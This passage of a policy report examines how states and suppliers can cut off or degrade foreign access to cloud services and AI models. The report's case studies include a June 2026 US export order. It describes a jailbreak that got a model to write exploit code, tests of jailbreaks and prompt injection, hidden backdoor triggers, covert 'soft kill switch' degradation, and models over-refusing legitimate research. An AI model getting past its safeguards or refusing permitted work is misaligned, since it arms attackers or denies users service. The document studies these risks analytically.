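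The case shows that a dependent country has to worry about governments other than the provider's own. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe and had reason to fear European penalties. It also seems to have suspended service before it was sure that the law required it. A cautious company can cut off more customers than a sanctions order requires, and for a hospital, an eight-day suspension would be a long one.

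SpaceX didn't need a government order to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink because, as Chavez puts it, the company controlled the service and set the terms. Ukraine had relied on the satellite network since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In September 2022 it asked SpaceX to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in September 2022, including the Kherson region, and that this disrupted a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

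Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A company can reasonably refuse to let customers use a civilian service for an attack, particularly one it thinks could start a wider war. Musk also said American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from providing coverage there without government approval, so the law may have contributed to that decision. The sanctions do not explain the limits on drones elsewhere in Ukraine.

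SpaceX gave no end date for its limits. In June 2023 the US Defense Department confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract made the US government, which has considerable influence over SpaceX, a customer of the company.

All these cases involve American providers, which dominate the market outside China, so we can infer little from them about how Beijing would behave. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government forbid organisations in China from dealing with foreign parties that it lists. A ministry using Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh would also have to ask who can suspend its account.

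### The attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fire-fighting. It advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into several zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. A customer that had spread its systems across the zones could still lose its service, because Amazon's design was based on the assumption that accidents would rarely strike two zones at once, and an enemy can deliberately hit two.

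No supplier's promise removes this risk, because cloud contracts typically excuse the provider for acts of war, and a refund would not restore a service such as X-ray reading. Keeping a working copy of the service elsewhere helps. Five months before the attacks, War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) warned that Gulf data centres were both targets and potential single points of failure. It recommended contracts with more than one cloud company and automatic switching to data centres in allied countries.

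That advice conflicts with a common idea of sovereignty. War on the Rocks also notes that Saudi and Emirati data rules favour hosting within the country, above all for government and regulated industries. If a ministry keeps every copy of its data at home, a foreign government will find it harder to cut off access, but an enemy will find it easier to destroy the data by bombing. Ukraine made the opposite choice in 2022 and moved government records to foreign clouds to protect them from Russian missiles. It became more dependent on American companies, but this was surely the right choice while Russia was bombing it.

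### What sovereign clouds change

American cloud companies have responded to fears of a cut-off by selling sovereign clouds, services designed to limit foreign control over their operation or data. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) divides them into clouds that the American company runs itself, clouds that a local partner runs on the American company's technology, and clouds with no connection to the American company's global network. The table compares what would happen to five sovereign clouds if the United States sanctioned the customer.

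| Service | Who operates it | Who sends updates | Who holds the code | Effect of a US sanctions order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft, with European oversight | Microsoft | Microsoft, with a copy in Switzerland | Microsoft must stop unless a judge suspends the order |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German subsidiaries, with staff living in the EU | Amazon | Amazon, with a copy for its EU staff | Service might continue for a time without the parent's help |
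| S3NS | A French company that Thales controls | Google, with checks by S3NS | Google | S3NS could continue, but might lose updates |
| Bleu | A joint venture of Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft | Microsoft | Bleu could continue, but might lose updates |
| Google Distributed Cloud, disconnected version | The customer or a local contractor | Google, through files that the operator loads | Google | Service continues, with no new fixes |

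Amazon has separated its European Sovereign Cloud physically and in software from its other regions, and says the cloud can keep running if its links to the rest of the world fail. Most American sanctions programmes bind companies organised in the United States, but not automatically their foreign subsidiaries. Amazon's German subsidiaries might therefore have a legal argument for continuing to serve a sanctioned ministry, but the American parent that owns them could not help them do it. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore judge that this structure gives narrower protection from foreign jurisdiction than a partner-owned cloud.

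Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European operations. Milward told the UK committee that the company would also defend government customers in American courts. A lawsuit could take years, and the customer would be protected meanwhile only if a judge suspended the order. Milward also argued that a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon have no business. That is a good reason to trust Microsoft's intentions, but the committee was asking about orders from the US government.

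According to Chavez, European partners could use the copy of Microsoft's code in Switzerland if someone forced Microsoft to stop its service. They would have to turn the source code into working software, find engineers who understood it, and run it on enough machines. Microsoft owns the data centres that run it today. The copy would also become increasingly outdated once Microsoft stopped updating it.

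An order might forbid Microsoft to hand over the code or to help anyone use it, so the partners would be in a much stronger position if they had access and had practised using it before the order came. Until the partners have rebuilt a working service in a rehearsal, no government can know whether the copy of the code would restore its systems in weeks or in years. The copy would be almost no help in a case like Khan's, where one person lost an account and the rest of Microsoft's European business carried on.

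S3NS and Bleu each put a French company between the customer and the American provider. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as protection against foreign demands for data. It probably protects less well against a cut-off, which, as Chavez argues, can work through any American input. If Washington sanctioned a French ministry and S3NS kept serving it, Google's lawyers might conclude that every update Google sent to S3NS also served the ministry. Google could then ask S3NS to choose between keeping the ministry as a customer and receiving the updates that all its customers need. The ICC reportedly faced that kind of choice over Khan. The EU's proposed cloud law, which would grade services partly by who owns them, would not by itself solve this problem.

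A disconnected cloud is the hardest kind to cut off, because the supplier cannot turn it off remotely. Its operator brings in updates as files and can keep using the last version it received if the supplier stops sending them. Meinhardt and colleagues mention systems that the Malaysian company DNeX operates with Google's technology, though they report doubts about how disconnected such systems are. Microsoft's Milward described Azure Local as able to run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain types of work, which leaves the duration open.

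For this protection, the customer has to house, staff and maintain the machines, and accept a smaller choice of services. Milward told the committee that Microsoft's cloud offered about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from within the UK. A British hospital that insisted on local machines would therefore lose more than four-fifths of the services, even if it disconnected nothing. That may be acceptable for a system that sorts X-rays, which needs one good model, but it would be much harder for a ministry whose staff use the newest models every day.

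## What did the American withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 show?

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy each caused a named customer to lose service. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models for all customers worldwide. Both models were available again to at least some users within three weeks, and no court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

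### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its filters blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending their systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials.

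The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fortune (2026) found nothing in the letter that changed the restrictions on Fable 5. The partners who regained Mythos 5 then were all American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Reports differ on which of these two dates ended the episode. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days.

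Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The shutdown probably did little lasting damage. The two models had been available to customers for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before. An order against every Claude model would have been far worse for a ministry that had built its systems on them a year earlier.

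### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. An email address and a payment card do not show a user's citizenship, and a single account held by an American bank might serve thousands of employees of many nationalities.

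The lack of nationality checks gave foreign customers some accidental protection, because Washington could not cut them off without cutting off Americans too. If AI companies start verifying who their users are, which they may do for good security reasons, a similar order will disrupt American users much less, so a government will find it easier to issue and keep in force.

Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Anthropic gave no separate reason for this, but it was probably because the licence requirement applied to the two models by name, regardless of which company sold access to them. The cloud companies are also American and would have faced the same problem of checking nationality.

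Anthropic reopened its own services first and promised to restore the cloud versions as quickly as possible. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the 1 July restoration included cloud services, so the extra wait for cloud customers seems to have been short.

A hospital that buys the same model through both Amazon and Google therefore has two cloud providers but only one model supplier. It is protected if one cloud fails, but not if a government restricts the model. To guard against a restriction, it would need a model from another developer, preferably one under another government.

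### Does answering a prompt export a model?

The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something that did not need one before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the breadth of the June order was unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

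Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the two provisions that BIS cited with the rest of export law, and finds the legal basis novel and uncertain.

One of the provisions, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered Canadians and Danes as well as Russians, and BIS did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That description fits a powerful new model better, but BIS still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

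When a doctor in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the doctor receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The table lists four things that BIS might call the export.

| Possible export | What the rules cover | Fit with the June order |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Technology that someone sends abroad or releases to a foreign national | Fits employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary users |
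| Access to the running model | Inside the United States, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner | Poor, because BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release |
| Remote use of the computers | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations | Poor |
| The model's answers | Information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Possible for some answers about cyberattacks, but not for all use |

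The exclusion of object code is another problem for the government. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run but people can hardly read. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. A Fable user gets less than object code, because the program stays on the supplier's machines.

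The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's skill, selling answers does in practice pass on technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules already tolerate the same risk with object code. That seems right as a reading of the current regulations, although distillation may be a good reason to change them.

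Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped an attacker build hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models themselves, so BIS would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members doubted whether existing law covered such use.

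Other laws would not have helped much. BIS no longer had a list entry for model weights, because the entry was removed along with the Diffusion Rule. The Treasury's sanctions reach services more easily, and already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The November 2026 rule on remote computing does not settle the question either, because it requires a licence for shipments of chips, not for the answers a model sends abroad.

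On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5, sued the government in a federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

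The order looks legally weak as applied to ordinary users, but this protected nobody because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, while objecting publicly. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, so it may never have to defend it in court, and BIS can still try the same legal theory again.

### A safety measure or a show of power over allies?

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. In its own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

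If those tests are right, the order took very little away from foreign hackers, who could have used the Chinese model instead, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result. Even if the order was mistaken, several facts suggest that officials issued it mainly because they were worried about the jailbreak.

According to Sacks, the administration asked for a fix or a complete withdrawal, which would have affected Americans too. Restricting access by nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. But export law covers only exports, so officials who wanted a model off the market that evening had to frame their order as a restriction on foreigners. The outcome also fits this explanation. Users around the world got Fable 5 back once Anthropic had improved its filter and made security commitments. A better filter would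 hardly have satisfied officials who objected to foreign users as such.

Hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, and the two sides were still fighting over the designation in two federal courts in June. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

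Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The officials' treatment of OpenAI makes pure revenge less likely. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

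The evidence that Washington meant to show its power over allies is weaker. Coercion requires a demand, and both Sacks's account and Anthropic's describe a dispute between a government and a company, with no demand on a foreign state. But the order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital was in the same legal position as a Russian intelligence agency.

European officials objected to this. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A European Commission spokesman told reporters that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was more ambivalent. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such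 models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV.

Within five days the allies were also negotiating. *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June on supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that access was in both sides' interest and pointed to Europe's growing market for industrial AI (The National, 2026). Washington had gained some leverage without making any demands, because governments that feared losing access had begun to explain what they could offer in return.

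The withdrawal also hurt the United States' standing in Europe. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the shutdown as a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services, and calls for more European digital autonomy. Brussels was already planning to reduce its reliance on American technology, and the German Marshall Fund says the "snap decision" reinforced the view that Washington was unreliable.

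On balance, the June order looks more like a hurried safety measure under an unsuitable law than a message to allies. Foreign governments still had good reason to worry, because they had learned that one department could withdraw an American model from their hospitals and ministries in an evening, over a dispute that didn't involve them. Later events, however, are more consistent with a message to allies.

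### Who gets new models since June

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities, which it calls covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

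The order expressly creates no compulsory licence for new models. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it. But after the events of June, a company that turned down a voluntary request had reason to fear another export control letter. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) reached much the same conclusion.

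Officials' statements partly support them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI gave the government the names of GPT-5.6's first users, and launched the model more widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light in a report on 8 July.

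The executive order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the American organisations that should get help with cybersecurity, including access to covered models where appropriate, but it gives foreign governments no role. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that by September membership of the trusted partner programme had become one of the most sought-after privileges in American business, and that confusion about the programme was widespread.

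The detailed rules might have answered some of these questions, but the White House decided to show them only to selected companies, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the rules exempt cheaper open models. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, and one of the open questions listed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

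Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. On 1 September Anthropic released two successors. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). All of those partners were American, and the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1.

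The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report. One reason a senior American official gave was "Because they're American companies". The official also said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models.

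That concern is reasonable, because a model good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and every additional organisation that holds it could leak or misuse it. Allies also gain something from American testing, since a fix for a widely used program protects its users everywhere. But such a fix doesn't address flaws in software that only British hospitals use.

A 30-day delay may matter because developers replace their models quickly. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, an ally that received each new version 30 days after the US government would be without the newest one for more than a third of the time. The wait could be longer, since the 30 days in the executive order come before release to any trusted partner, and the order does not entitle foreign governments to be trusted partners.

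A foreign government can therefore buy the models on general sale, as any company can, unless Washington restricts them again. To use the most capable restricted models, or to test models before release, a foreign government needs consent from both the US government and the developer. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to bring in more international partners as quickly as possible, but it has not given a date.

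The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace these informal arrangements with public rules and court review, and cites the proposed Frontier Act as an early attempt. Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026.

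## What power lies in deciding when a model is updated?

A government that gets a new model on release day may still have little say over what happens to it afterwards. The developer of a hosted model can change how it behaves, or replace it, while the service stays online. If a supplier replaces the model that reads a hospital's X-rays, the radiologists may not notice until the new model misses something the old one would have caught.

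### Four rights over a model's versions

An agreement that promises "access to the latest model" can fail to distinguish between four rights. A hospital that uses the model needs to receive updates when someone finds a security flaw. It also needs to be able to postpone an update while it checks whether the new version reads X-rays as well as the old one, and to keep the old version if it does not. It may also need to modify the model, for example because its patients differ from those in the training data.

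How a customer gets the model mostly determines which of these rights it has. Licensed weights fall between hosted and open-weight models. The developer does not release the weights publicly but gives the customer a copy to run on its own machines.

| Right | Hosted model | Licensed weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive updates | Yes, while the account is open | If the licence promises them | Only if the developer publishes them |
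| Refuse or postpone updates | Sometimes, until the old version retires | Yes, unless the licence requires updating | Yes |
| Keep an old version | Only by special arrangement | Usually, while the licence lasts | Yes |
| Modify the model | Only with the supplier's tools | If the licence allows it | Yes, within the licence terms |

The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw the tools customers use to modify it. OpenAI used to let customers fine-tune its models, or train them further on their own examples. In May 2026 it closed this service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning either. Their existing fine-tuned versions will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. A ministry that had adapted a model to a minority language would then have lost both the adapted model and the means of making another.

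### How much notice developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It may shorten any of these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

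Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, which is due to retire on 11 December. But in October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be retired in three months, and its list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

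If the hospital needs 90 days to test a new version on old scans and approve it, six months' notice is plenty, and three months' notice leaves two days to spare. With 60 days' notice, the hospital would have no approved model for a month unless it had started testing before the announcement. Anthropic makes it easier to start early by publishing the earliest date on which it might retire each model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

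A year is still a short time for a public service to be able to use a model. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months. At that rate, a five-year hospital contract would outlast four or five models. The recommended replacement can also change while customers are testing it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in the summer, but by November the company was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

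The retirement date also depends on who hosts the model. In a support answer from March, Microsoft (2026) gave 5 February 2027 as the retirement date for the same version of GPT-5 on its Azure cloud, eight weeks after OpenAI's date. For an older model, Microsoft gave customers on its standard plan until 31 March 2026 and those on several other plans until 1 October. Smaller hosts may give much less time. Under DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*, customers first get notice 14 days before a model is retired, though models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have separate terms. A hospital that rents an open-weight model from such a host loses much of the benefit of open weights unless it also keeps a copy and has somewhere to run it.

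Developers have an ordinary reason to retire old models, which take up machines that new ones need. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement forces customers to switch to other models and deprives researchers of models they are studying. It has promised to preserve the weights, but this does not help a hospital that can no longer use the model.

Suppliers still choose the retirement dates and can change them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, restored it after users said they needed more time, and later gave them 15 days' notice of its final removal (OpenAI, 2026). The company also says that some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Nothing suggests that a government timed any of these retirements to put pressure on a foreign customer. But a supplier state could ask its firms to refuse an extension, or could offer one in return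 for a concession.

### Changed behaviour under the same name

A customer can object only to changes it knows about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers and seven hosting companies on how openly they report changes to models already in service. All nine developers offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to tie a service to one fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one described in the published safety tests.

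This problem occurs with both American and Chinese suppliers. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for a succession of models since May 2024, and Anthropic's undated model names also point to whichever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek's total score matched those of the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, and was well above Meta's.

Even if a customer chooses a fixed version of a model, the supplier can still change the filters and hidden instructions around it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design, in matched sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the protein was. Some models refused almost none of the questions and one refused 95 per cent, but the developer's home country did not predict a model's refusal rate.

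Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous requests, so its additional refusals mostly blocked legitimate research. Almost all the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, so the researchers attribute them more to the service through which customers reach the models than to the models' weights. If they are right, Anthropic could change which requests a laboratory's model refuses without changing the weights.

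Other evidence suggests that models change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. That single failure is weak evidence of a hidden update, because models also vary by chance. In 2023, researchers who put the same questions to unchanged versions of OpenAI's models found that 2.8 to 7 per cent of the answers differed.

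The differences that *Test Before You Deploy* reports between named versions are more convincing. Some Claude versions returned empty files where an older one had filled them in, or wrapped their output in extra data. Changes like these could make a hospital's software fail even if the model read every X-ray correctly.

Testing before a switch helps, but it can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a new version misreads one scan in 1,000 that the old version read correctly. If the hospital tests it on 500 old scans, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. The hospital would need about 3,000 scans to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. It also cannot count on being able to pick out the scans most likely to be misread and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared successive versions of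 open-weight models on programming tasks and found no general way to predict which answers would get worse.

### What official tests of Chinese models found

The most detailed official tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The results vary widely with the model, the language and the wording of the request.

| Model | Tester and date | Test | Result |
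|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests; the American models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Ability tests, and political questions in four languages | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
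| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | A set of ability benchmarks | About eight months behind the leading models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Ability, security and refusal tests | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Attacks using 41 known flaws in a browser engine, and on a simulated company network | Scored 32% on the browser flaws, the best open-weight result so far |

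A ministry that tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of its political bias. A similar problem arose with refusals in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating one. A buyer who ran only the first test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

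CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the version Z.ai hosts may behave differently. It also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the model's safeguards. Hospitals can therefore stop a model from refusing requests they need answered, but criminals can do the same for harmful requests.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so these results compare the most the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them.

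CAISI is not a neutral party. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who oversees it, said of the DeepSeek results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", an argument that would apply equally to a Malaysian hospital's use of Claude. The tests are more useful than his statement, because DeepSeek's weights are public and the Malaysian health ministry can repeat many of the tests itself, including in Malay. It cannot inspect a closed American model in the same way.

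### Fighter jets without their source code

Military buyers argued over similar rights before they began buying AI. India is negotiating to buy 114 Rafale fighter jets from France for perhaps $40 billion. France reportedly does not intend to share the source code of the radar, the mission computer or the electronic-warfare system (Defence24, *India challenges France over Rafale technology*). India therefore needs French authorisation for any substantial modification, including fitting its own weapons (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*).

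Building the jets in India would not solve this. India would build 90 of the 114 jets under the proposal, according to the Indian news site The Wire, and its air force could still be unable to change their software freely. India approved the purchase in principle in February 2026, but MiGFlug's *India’s Rafale Deal Hits a Firewall* (2026) reported in August that the two sides had still not agreed on software access.

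France has a commercial interest in protecting its designs, and it does not seem to be singling India out. Quwa, a defence news site, says the United Arab Emirates and Germany have met the same resistance. France could compromise by providing software interfaces that let India connect its own weapons without seeing the code. The Wire reports that the Emirates already has such an agreement for its guided munitions. This would give India a limited right to modify the aircraft. India could also keep flying the Rafales it had bought with their old software.

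A country that builds its military systems on a hosted AI model may have neither of those protections. It may also not know what the model will refuse to do. An engineer with a jet's source code can look for the instruction that blocks a foreign missile, but nobody can find a model's refusals by reading its billions of weights. The buyer has to test for them, and with a hosted model that means sending its military scenarios to a foreign company. Gupta also cites reports that Anthropic's rules for classified military use will differ from those for its standard products. An ally could then face limits that the American armed forces do not.

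Developers can have good moral reasons for such limits, but a buyer needs to know about them before a war starts. Open weights let a buyer test a model privately, though a developer could in principle train the model to misbehave only in response to a certain trigger. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and then detected them by looking for changes in the models' answers to a fixed set of questions. It is much harder to be sure that a model contains no such behaviour.

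Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service down, reduces its accuracy or substitutes an older model. She gives no example of a government doing this to an AI customer. Such interference would be hard to prove, because ordinary updates and random variation can look much the same. Secrecy makes the tactic better suited to sabotage than to coercion, since a government that doesn't know it is under pressure has no reason to concede. To use it as leverage, the supplier state would have to hint at what it was doing.

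### Why customers still need updates

A customer that froze its model to avoid these risks would face others. The model would still read the same scan as well as it ever did, but attackers would keep finding new ways to trick it, and flaws would build up in the software that runs it.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it was processing. In 2026, CAISI found that none of the publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. A hospital that had stayed on R1-0528 would have missed that improvement.

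Suppliers also need to be able to fix dangerous faults for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it tightened Fable 5's filter after the June 2026 withdrawal. If each customer could veto such a fix, an attacker would only need to find one customer that had refused it. It therefore makes sense for customers to accept urgent security fixes immediately but test a replacement model before switching to it. OpenAI's terms make a similar distinction by allowing shorter notice for safety reasons. However, the supplier decides what counts as a safety reason, and a stricter filter can block legitimate work, as it did in Weidener and colleagues' tests.

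Customers need security fixes, so a state can gain leverage by withholding them. The United States recognised this danger in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, partly because the Russian government could make the company put malicious code into an update or withhold an important one. New sales had to stop on 20 July, but Kaspersky could keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September, about 100 days after the announcement. Officials evidently preferred to allow updates they distrusted for that period rather than leave computers unprotected at once. That September, Kaspersky's software replaced itself with another company's antivirus program on many American computers, which surprised some of their owners.

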